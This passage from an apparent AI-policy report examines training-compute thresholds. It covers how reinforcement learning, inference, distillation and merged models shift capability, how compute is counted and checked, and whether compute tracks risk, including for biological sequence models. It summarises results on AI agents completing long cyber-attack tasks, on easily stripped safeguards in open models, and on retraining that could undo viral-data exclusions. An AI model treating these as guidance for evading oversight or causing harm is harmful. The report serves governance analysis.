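| Tools | A little fine-tuning; ordinary software does the rest | Toolformer, which can use a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% of training compute |
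| Distillation and synthetic data | Training and running a larger model | A small model learns from a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% of training compute |

Most of the improvements studied helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent as much compute as the original training. Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much compute.

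Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results instead of running their own experiments, and many of their figures are lower bounds. The gains are also mostly narrow, such as the help a calculator gives with arithmetic. More pretraining improves almost everything, so a gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model equal to one trained with 20 times the compute.

These estimates predate reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites a compute-equivalent gain of 10 for such models on tests of science and competition mathematics.

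### Reinforcement learning grew from almost nothing

A developer trains a reasoning model with reinforcement learning by having it write many attempted solutions, called rollouts, to problems whose solutions a program can check. Most of the compute goes into writing the rollouts, which is the same work the model does when it answers users.

Few developers publish how much compute this takes. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, is an exception. It measured each stage of training for its open Olmo 3 models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the 32-billion-parameter base model took 1.12 million chip-hours to train. The post-training that produced its reasoning version took about 97,000, or 8 per cent of the combined total. Generating rollouts, which averaged over 10,000 tokens each, used 87 per cent of the energy in that post-training.

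Commercial developers seem to be using a growing share of training compute after pretraining. When governments wrote the first thresholds, the standard view was that pretraining took about 99 per cent of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 per cent, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The coding company Cursor states in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that post-training the model took more compute than pretraining its base model.

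Even a law that counts reinforcement learning, as California's does, would have captured very little of this growth. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and uses another 1 per cent of that for reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning compute by 100 makes it equal to pretraining, but the total only rises from 4.04 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP, still below the American threshold of 10^26. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute takes the total to 4.4 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

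Early increases in reinforcement learning compute improved models' abilities a lot. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates the gains from charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. As this compute grew 10,000-fold, accuracy on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from about 26 to 88 per cent. Ord thinks o3's reinforcement learning still used much less compute than its pretraining.

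Ord also thinks the gains that take little compute are nearly over. On the same charts, a 100-fold increase in inference compute improves scores as much as a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data are limited, since OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, and that better algorithms have probably raised the returns since o3. If Ord is right, further progress through reinforcement learning will quickly increase total training compute, and thresholds that count reinforcement learning will start to capture that progress. In 2025, Epoch AI expected growth in reasoning training to slow to about fourfold a year once it made up most of the training budget.

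### Scores rise with the compute a user buys

Reinforcement learning also teaches a model to use much longer reasoning. Ord estimates that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from this longer reasoning, and that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could use about 30 times as many tokens as the model it was probably built from. Users pay for those tokens each time they ask a question.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The table shows the average gain for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

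| Test | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

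The small gains on the two software tests are weak evidence about the effect of inference compute, because evaluators already allow large budgets on those tests and the increase was less than twofold. The HealthBench result is more informative, because a budget 625 times larger made almost no difference. Extra tokens help most where a model can check its work, for example by running code.

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, because a model could submit many answers and got credit if any of them was right. A user who can't recognise a correct answer would gain less. In half the runs, the model was also told after each submission whether the answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

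An attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has succeeded, because a break-in either works or fails. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of the longest cyber tasks that a model has at least an 80 per cent chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For the best models tested, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens.

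AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that agents' performance on longer simulated attacks kept rising with the logarithm of inference compute. Increasing inference from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no special skill from the user.

These budgets are tiny next to a training run. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters that processes 50 million tokens uses

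2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^7 = 10^19 FLOP

That is a ten-millionth of the American threshold. Adding one user's inference compute to the training total would barely change it, even if that compute greatly improved the model's performance on the task. Adding all users' inference compute would produce a large number, but one that mostly reflects how popular the model is. Pistillo and colleagues note that a widely used model's total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

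### Many attempts and many models

Instead of buying one long attempt, a user can buy many short ones. If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 50 tries. Real attempts are less independent because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, and somebody still has to find the good answer among the bad ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks where each step changes the environment for the next.

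Different models can also work together. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law-firm note by Harned, describes a system in which six openly available models each see the others' answers before improving on them. Together they beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, although each took less than 10^26 operations to train. The test predicts which of two answers people would prefer, so the result is better evidence about pleasant writing than about dangerous skills. But it does show that a group of models can perform better than any of its members while every member stays below a threshold.

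### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation moves most of the compute to another model's account. Take a student with 8 billion parameters that trains on 1 trillion tokens, and a teacher with 400 billion parameters that trained on 20 trillion:

Student: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

Teacher: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP

The teacher used a thousand times as much training compute as the student and is well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The student is below even the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model. If the teacher generated all trillion of the student's training tokens, that took another 8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 17 times the student's own training compute. The student's total would still be far below 10^25 FLOP with that included. Only a rule that also added the teacher's training compute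 would put both models above the systemic-risk threshold.

A distilled student model is not a full substitute for its teacher. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Epoch AI also expects that a model below some number of parameters can't be a strong general agent, no matter how it is trained. Small student models may therefore be most worrying where a danger depends on one narrow skill.

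A model's output can also help train a successor of the same size or larger. Morrison and colleagues report that the Allen Institute used about 4.9 million chip-hours to generate synthetic data for Olmo 3, compared with 1.5 million for all the final training runs. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the data generation ran on slower chips, but it was clearly a large part of the work.

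Ord is more concerned about repeating the process, as DeepMind did with its Go program, AlphaGo Zero. The program's network could suggest moves without searching ahead. Searching through thousands of possible continuations before each move made it play much better but took much more compute. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of that search directly, and used the improved network to start the next round. A language-model developer could similarly use inference compute to make each new model more capable. It could have a model reason at great length about mathematics or programming, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model to produce them with less reasoning.

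Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of this in public data and found conditions that favour it but no direct evidence. Developers increasingly train small models that are cheap to run. The cost of reaching a given score on one broad index was also falling about 73-fold a year, though that estimate varies greatly with the method.

### Why a number fixed at the end of training may not be enough

Within days of o1's release, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argued in *An Extraordinary Alien*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that a model's danger no longer depends directly on training compute once it can do better by thinking for longer. He suspected that o1-mini, the smaller version, was far below every proposed threshold, yet it outperformed much larger models at competition mathematics. Ball considered extending regulation to inference but rejected the idea because a government would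 have to monitor all use of language models, or make developers and cloud companies do so. This would invade privacy and drive users to systems out of the government's reach.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, puts numbers on the argument. From earlier research he takes a rule of thumb in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining compute + 0.7 × extra orders of inference compute

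A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. That is above both the European and American thresholds, though the model would legally fall below them. Few people could afford that much inference for every task, but an attacker might need it for only a handful.

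Ord also explains why a regulator can't simply add inference compute to the count. Current thresholds apply to a model, regardless of who runs it. A threshold that included inference would also depend on how the model is used, so the same weights could be exempt when one person runs them and covered when another does. He suggests keeping 10^26 for most models and setting a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for those trained to benefit from long reasoning. He admits that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. Since most leading models are now reasoning models, the lower threshold would apply to most of them.

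High running costs offer only temporary protection, because they fall fast. Epoch AI, in its reply to Ord, estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by up to tenfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

### Does the base model still set the limit?

Defenders of thresholds reply that inference can only elicit capabilities a model gained in training. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. To score 70 per cent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude). His token counts differ by a factor of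 only 14, which makes inference a better substitute for training compute than he suggests.

This is consistent with Ord's rule, since a weight of 0.7 on inference means that about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace one order of magnitude of training compute. The two differ on how far this substitution can go. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens in every period he studied, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP probably couldn't make use of 10,000 times the inference. Ord had acknowledged such plateaus but expected developers to raise the point at which they begin, and on most of the tests in Ruiloba Portilla's data the useful number of tokens has grown. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that on FrontierMath the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving.

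It is less clear that pretraining moves the plateau. The best comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI released them together. The larger model, trained with nine times the compute, scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token, though on another test the smaller model gained more.

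OpenAI's main products suggest otherwise. According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o, and 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. If so, GPT-5 needed a large pretraining run, as the reply says, but a regulator could not have inferred from the size of that run that GPT-5 was far more capable than GPT-4o.

Small experiments suggest that developers will continue to need both pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated how best to divide a fixed compute budget between the two. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 per cent for one with 680 million. Frontier models are far larger, so the trend may not hold for them. In the simplified mathematical model of *An Analytical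 Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share.

The base model can also come from someone else. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by continuing its pretraining on code and then applying large-scale reinforcement learning. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pretraining loss led to better results from reinforcement learning, which supports the view that the base model matters. But Cursor did not have to pay for the original run. Once a developer publishes the weights of a strong base model, other companies can add to its abilities with much smaller runs.

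Cursor reused the same base model for Composer 2.5, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor also says it is training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute, which would make little sense if post-training could replace a better base model.

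## Can training compute be counted and checked?

A threshold works only if developers can calculate a model's training compute and officials can check the result. Calculating it is easier than checking it. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give formulas, and most of the remaining disagreement is about which operations to count. California's and New York's laws prescribe no formula or margin of error, although New York's new oversight office can make rules to implement the state's act.

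### Two ways to count one training run

The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass. For ordinary transformers this reduces to the 6ND rule. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here, N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips achieved. The European Commission lets a provider use either method, or another one, as long as the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure.

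By the 6ND rule, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For the hardware method, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, give the size of Meta's cluster as 16,384 H100 chips. The H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Suppose that all the chips ran for 80 days (6.9 million seconds) at 40 per cent of peak:

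16,384 × (6.9 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 18 per cent more than the first estimate. At 50 per cent of peak, which the Commission assumes in its examples, the total is 5.6 × 10^25, almost one and a half times the first estimate.

Utilisation is usually the least certain input. Erben and colleagues put the normal range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent, so this input alone can change the compute estimate threefold. A developer can calculate utilisation from the number of tokens the cluster processes per second and the operations each token needs. But the operations per token come from the 6ND rule, so the two methods agree by construction and cannot be used to check each other.

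Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They proposed that providers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which for Llama would be about 4.1 × 10^25. The Commission asks for only one figure, to two significant digits, but the second digit conveys little information given the 30 per cent margin of error.

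None of this affects Llama's legal status, because every estimate falls between the European and American thresholds, but it does matter for a provider whose best estimate is 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure could be 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold, but the duty to notify depends on the estimate, so the provider need only keep monitoring its compute. For estimates between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the permitted error is large enough to put a model on the wrong side of the European threshold.

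### What belongs in the total

Sara Hooker argued in a 2024 critique of thresholds that training compute is hard to track over a model's whole life, and that it was unclear how to count the compute of models made of several expert networks. The answers to these questions can change the compute total far more than the choice of formula does.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for settling them. Developers would count everything they spend on a project before the final system is ready, except openly available resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. They could use reasonable estimates, but would have to provide itemised reports that an auditor can check. Cost and compute would have separate thresholds, and both the thresholds and the accounting rules would be updated regularly. The table compares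 this approach with the Commission's final guidelines and the advice of Erben and colleagues.

| Does it count? | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments and abandoned runs | No | No | Yes, though basic research is a grey area |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | Only if the data depend on the model in training | Yes |
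| Training a teacher model | No | No, unless teacher and student train together | Yes, unless the teacher is openly available |
| Training of weights taken from other models | Yes | In part, to avoid double counting | No, if openly available |

**Failed runs.** The Commission does not count compute that helps a model only through the lessons its developers learned. If a company abandons a run after 5 × 10^24 FLOP and then trains its final model with 8 × 10^24, the official total is 8 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. Counting both runs would give 1.3 × 10^25, which is above it. Erben and colleagues compare discarded runs to published research, which also helps later models without being counted in their totals. Casper and colleagues reply that leaving out discarded runs hides a substantial part of development from oversight.

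Generating synthetic data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the weight updates would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private data, including rejected samples. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly available data, because a provider may be unable to tell synthetic data from other public text.

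This broad count applies only to the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. For the 10^23 threshold that marks a general-purpose model, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights, so one model can have two official totals.

**Teacher models.** In the earlier distillation example, the student model passes 10^25 FLOP only if the total includes its teacher's training. The Commission leaves that training out, while Casper and colleagues would include it if the teacher was private. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget excludes the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped train it. They had supported the inclusion of teachers' training in the Commission's draft guidelines, but the final version dropped it.

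One reason to leave an auxiliary model's compute out of the total is that nobody can reliably measure how much of its training carries over to the main model, as Erben and colleagues point out. Counting all of that compute would also put a weak student model in the same legal class as its teacher. But a total that leaves out the teacher's compute gives little information about where a distilled model's abilities came from.

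**Merged models.** Developers can average the weights of several models or build a new model from existing parts. Suppose a developer merges two models that share a base trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and each received another 3 × 10^24 FLOP of specialised training. Erben and colleagues would count the base once, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, because it was trained only once. They are less sure how to count ten separately trained models of 10^25 FLOP each, combined into one mixture-of-experts model. The sum is 10^26 FLOP, but the combination may be little more capable than its best part, so they suggest counting only the compute of the component that used the most. The Commission's rule is to include the compute used to train the combined weights, which suggests using the sum.

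**Models that use only some of their parameters.** A mixture-of-experts model might have 1 trillion parameters, use 50 billion of them for each token, and be trained on 20 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, above the American threshold, if N includes all the parameters, but 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold, if N includes only the active ones. The lower figure is the better estimate of the computation done. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) specified active parameters in a footnote. The final guidelines define the formula with total parameters but offer it only for dense models, which use all their parameters for each token.

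**Low-precision and integer operations.** Halving the number of bits used to store each number typically doubles a chip's operations per second, so a hardware estimate must use the peak speed for the format the developer used. The Commission counts all floating-point operations equally, whatever their precision. This is reasonable at ordinary precisions, since Erben and colleagues report that models trained with 32-bit and 16-bit numbers perform almost equally well for the same FLOP. The Commission's guidelines do not specify how to treat integer operations, which the American laws expressly include.

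Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the 6ND rule could fall to 0.16 for BitNet, a type of model whose weights take only a few possible values. But they derive this figure from the energy each operation uses. Their adjustment conflicts with the Commission's rule of counting all operations equally, because an addition that uses little energy is still an operation.

### When a developer changes a finished model

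California's law counts the computing power a developer uses for later modifications, so a company that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then modifies it with another 2 × 10^25 has a frontier model. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably does not become a frontier developer, because the definition covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power. New York's amended act has the same wording.

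In the EU, any further work the original provider does on a model, including after release, counts as part of the same model, so its total training compute can pass 10^25 FLOP even years after pretraining. The EU AI Office had proposed treating a provider's modification of its own model as a distinct model if the modification used more than a third of the legal threshold and, for the upper tier, significantly changed the systemic risk. The final guidelines dropped this proposal.

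Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which for a model with systemic risk is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company modifying Llama 3.1 405B can therefore use almost four times as much compute before it becomes a provider as a company modifying a systemic-risk model whose training compute is unknown. If the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and its new provider must notify the Commission.

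The Commission chose a relative figure because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. It uses one third only as an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which it considers the real test. One third is high for that purpose. Post-training the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 base model into a reasoning model took about 9 per cent as many chip-hours as training the base. An outside company doing the same work would fall far below the threshold, although reasoning training can change a model's capabilities more than most modifications do. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and calls it primarily forward-looking.

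The version of the RAISE Act that the New York State Senate passed in 2025 had a distillation clause, which applied when the compute for the smaller model's final training run cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent of an H100's peak, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the clause would have covered models trained with almost 30 times less compute than the main threshold. The smaller model also had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", which required the kind of judgement that a compute threshold is meant to avoid.

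The March 2026 amendment removed the clause (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), so the text that takes effect in January 2027 does not mention distillation.

### Can anyone check the figure?

In 2024 Heim and Koessler listed the enforcement of compute thresholds, including what information regulators need, as a subject for further research. Training compute is difficult to check because developers rarely publish their totals, so outsiders have to estimate them from partial information. GPT-4 reportedly trained on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each with a peak speed of roughly 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. If an outsider knows only this and that large runs usually last two to four months at 20 to 60 per cent of peak speed, the total could be anywhere from 7.8 × 10^24 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the EU threshold. Narrowing the range requires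 more information, most of which has to come from the developer.

The Commission can demand documents, and Erben and colleagues suggest several ways to test them:

- **Comparing estimates.** Officials could compare the hardware and architecture figures with each other and with the energy used. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That is a loose standard, since tenfold is the whole distance between the European and American thresholds, and a developer that falsified its inputs consistently would still pass.
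- **Comparing compute with performance.** A model that does unusually well for its reported compute could prompt an investigation. But Mertens and colleagues found 41-fold differences in efficiency among models from the same company and period, so strong performance is weak evidence of a false report.
- **Asking cloud companies.** Their billing records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. It is unclear whether the AI Act gives officials the power to obtain these records, and they would be less independent where the developer owns its data centres.
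- **Looking for undeclared runs.** Regulators could keep a register of large clusters, require cloud companies to identify their biggest customers and protect employees who report violations.

Registers and cloud records work best when training happens in one large cluster. If a developer spreads a run over many sites, each data centre's owner sees only part of the work, and each site may look too small to attract attention. The developer can still add up the operations at each site, so the total is harder to verify but not much harder to calculate. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers who train this way report the networking between sites. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as a single developer, but leave crowdsourced training, where many volunteers contribute computing power, to more detailed standards.

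### The incentive to stay below the line

A sharp threshold gives developers a reason to keep their official compute total below it. Even honest developers may choose methods whose compute counts for less under the rules. Erben and colleagues warn that this could steer research away from techniques that need a lot of compute now but might become valuable later.

Regulators can set broad rules for what counts toward a compute total. The Commission's general rule is to count everything that contributes to a model's capabilities, whether or not the guidelines mention it. Broad rules are harder to exploit than a fixed list of techniques, but they leave developers less certain of their totals.

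Casper and colleagues also propose separate cost and compute thresholds, either of which would be enough to trigger the rules. An invoice can then reveal spending that a compute estimate misses. California's vetoed SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act also used both measures, but they required a full-scale training run to pass both thresholds, so a developer could have stayed outside the law by keeping below either one.

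Advance reporting makes it harder for providers to choose a convenient total afterwards. The Commission expects providers to estimate their cumulative compute before the main pretraining run, and to keep checking it if the estimate is below 10^25. A provider that notifies the Commission must also describe how it reached the figure. California's law does not require developers to file a compute estimate with the state.

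The strongest reply to doubts about compute counts is a regulator's power to act without relying on the developer's total. If a provider passes 10^25 operations and fails to notify the European Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider. The provider's duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. To designate a model below the threshold, officials need evidence about the model itself, and an exact count of its operations matters much less. The American state laws give regulators no such power, so disputes over what to count matter more there, even though the laws give less detail about how to count it.

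## Does a more capable model pose more risk?

Regulators who use a compute threshold infer a model's capability from its training compute, then infer from that capability how much harm it is likely to cause. Either inference can fail on its own. Better algorithms weaken the first because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Even if compute measured capability exactly, the second would still depend on who can use the model and what obstacles they face.

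### What lies between ability and harm

For deliberate misuse, a rough formula separates the factors:

expected harm = M × (1 − s) × u × (1 − d) × H

M is the number of people who would try to misuse the model, and s is the share of attempts that its safeguards stop. The model's help raises each remaining attempt's chance of success by u. Defences outside the model, such as spam filters, stop a share d of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and H is the damage from each one that gets through. Capability mostly affects u, but it also affects H if the model makes worse kinds of attack possible. M and s depend largely on how the developer releases the model, and d depends largely on how well society defends itself.

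In an example with invented numbers, one company keeps a strong model on its own servers. The model raises an attacker's chance of success by 4 percentage points, but safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts. Another company publishes the weights of a weaker model that raises the chance by only 1 point. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says that users can generally remove the safeguards from a downloadable model easily and cheaply, so the example assumes that safeguards stop no attempts with the weaker model. All else being equal, the weaker model does five times as much harm (0.01 against 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002). A compute threshold between the two models would cover only the stronger one, which does less harm.

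Risk also depends on the tools a model controls. A model that can run code or operate laboratory software gives an attacker more help than the same model in a chat window. An agent with access to a company's servers can also accidentally do damage that a chatbot can't.

Capability still matters. If the other factors stay the same, a more capable model is more dangerous, and a model that doesn't help attackers adds no risk of this kind, however widely it spreads.

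### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone a link to a malicious website. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the fraudster need not show the model the website, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, they argue, most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about general biology, so a model would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering to rule out helping. Even a model that never wrote a false sentence could help with disinformation, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries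 and add the misleading context later.

If this is right, there is no amount of compute at which models become unsafe. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers settled on 10^26 "rather arbitrarily" because they had no meaningful basis for choosing a number. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

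They accept that some outputs are harmful in any context, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, so blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

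The argument weakens the case for having models police their own users more than it weakens the case for compute thresholds. A law can require developers to test their largest models without assuming that the tests will prove them safe. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want outside testers to give early warning of what attackers can do with the latest models. Somebody has to choose which models to test, and defenders of thresholds would use compute to make that choice.

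Their preferred measure, marginal risk, also depends on capability. It is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technology already make possible, given the defences in place. In 2024 they rated the marginal risk of open models for automatically finding software flaws as low. The UK AI Security Institute's later results on long cyber tasks are a good reason to repeat that assessment, although they don't measure marginal risk.

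### A lower line for biology

Compute is a weaker guide to risk for specialised models, because a small model can be very good at one dangerous task and useless at everything else. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data".

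Biological sequences are the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins. A model can learn to predict missing letters in them much as a chatbot learns to predict text, and researchers use such models to design drugs and interpret mutations. Halstead contrasts the risks of these models with the usual worry that a chatbot could help a novice do what experts can already do. Some biological tools could instead extend what experts can do, for example by helping them design a virus more dangerous than any known one.

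General compute thresholds miss specialised biological models mainly because these models use little training compute. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveyed 1,196 models released since September 2024, nearly all of them specialised. Where developers reported training compute, it ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, and the largest biological training runs used about a hundredth as much as frontier models. Legal definitions can also exclude biological models. California's law covers only models with general-purpose output. Halstead finds it unclear whether the EU's definition of a general-purpose model could include a tool that performs many biological tasks, and notes that some potentially risky tools perform too few tasks to qualify.

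At least four biological models have exceeded the 10^23 threshold. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, gives the figures for Evo 2 40B, ESM3, xTrimoPGLM-100B and Evo 1. The figure for EDEN comes from its developer, Basecamp Research. The other two figures are estimates from the 6ND rule.

| Model | Training data | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 |
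|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 40B | DNA from all domains of life | 40 billion | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22.5 |
| EDEN, largest version | DNA | 28 billion | 1.95 × 10^24 | 19.5 |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 10.7 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
| Evo 2 7B | DNA from all domains of life | 6.5 billion | About 9.4 × 10^22 | 0.94 |
| Evo 1 | DNA, mainly from microbes | 7 billion | 1.26 × 10^22 | 0.13 |
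| LucaVirus | Virus genomes and proteins | 1 billion | About 1.5 × 10^20 per pass through the data | 0.0015 |

The smaller Evo 2 model has 6.5 billion parameters, which puts it just below the compute threshold. The 7 billion in its name would put it just above, at 1.01 × 10^23 operations.

The word "primarily" left a gap in the order. Galactica, a language model with 120 billion parameters, was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, partly on protein and gene databases. Halstead counts it among the models above the biological threshold, but Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* concludes that the reporting requirement probably didn't apply to it, because most of its training data was not biological. By the same reasoning, a developer could use 10^25 FLOP to train a model on all roughly 7 billion known protein sequences and a larger amount of ordinary text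 without falling under either part of the order.

The biological threshold lapsed with the rest of the order in January 2025, and none of the three state laws on frontier models has a similar one.

### Does even the lower line track hazard?

Evo 2 40B used more training compute than any other model in the table, but its developers deliberately made it bad at the task that most worries biosecurity experts. They excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants. The model's predictions did not correlate with measurements of how mutations affect proteins from human viruses, and when Brixi and colleagues prompted it to produce such proteins, the results were essentially random. They warn that further training on the excluded kind of data, which would take far less compute than the original run,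 may undo this protection.

LucaVirus is the opposite case. Pan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, trained it on 25.4 billion tokens of virus data to help with tasks such as discovering viruses and finding antibodies. One pass through that data takes less than a six-hundredth of the compute in the order's biological threshold. The total is higher, because the model started from the weights of an earlier one and may have seen the data more than once. ESM3 has 98 times as many parameters but had no statistically significant advantage over LucaVirus on a standard test of predicting the effects of mutations. LucaVirus recognised which parts of a sequence code for proteins with 93.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.3 per cent for Evo 2 7B.

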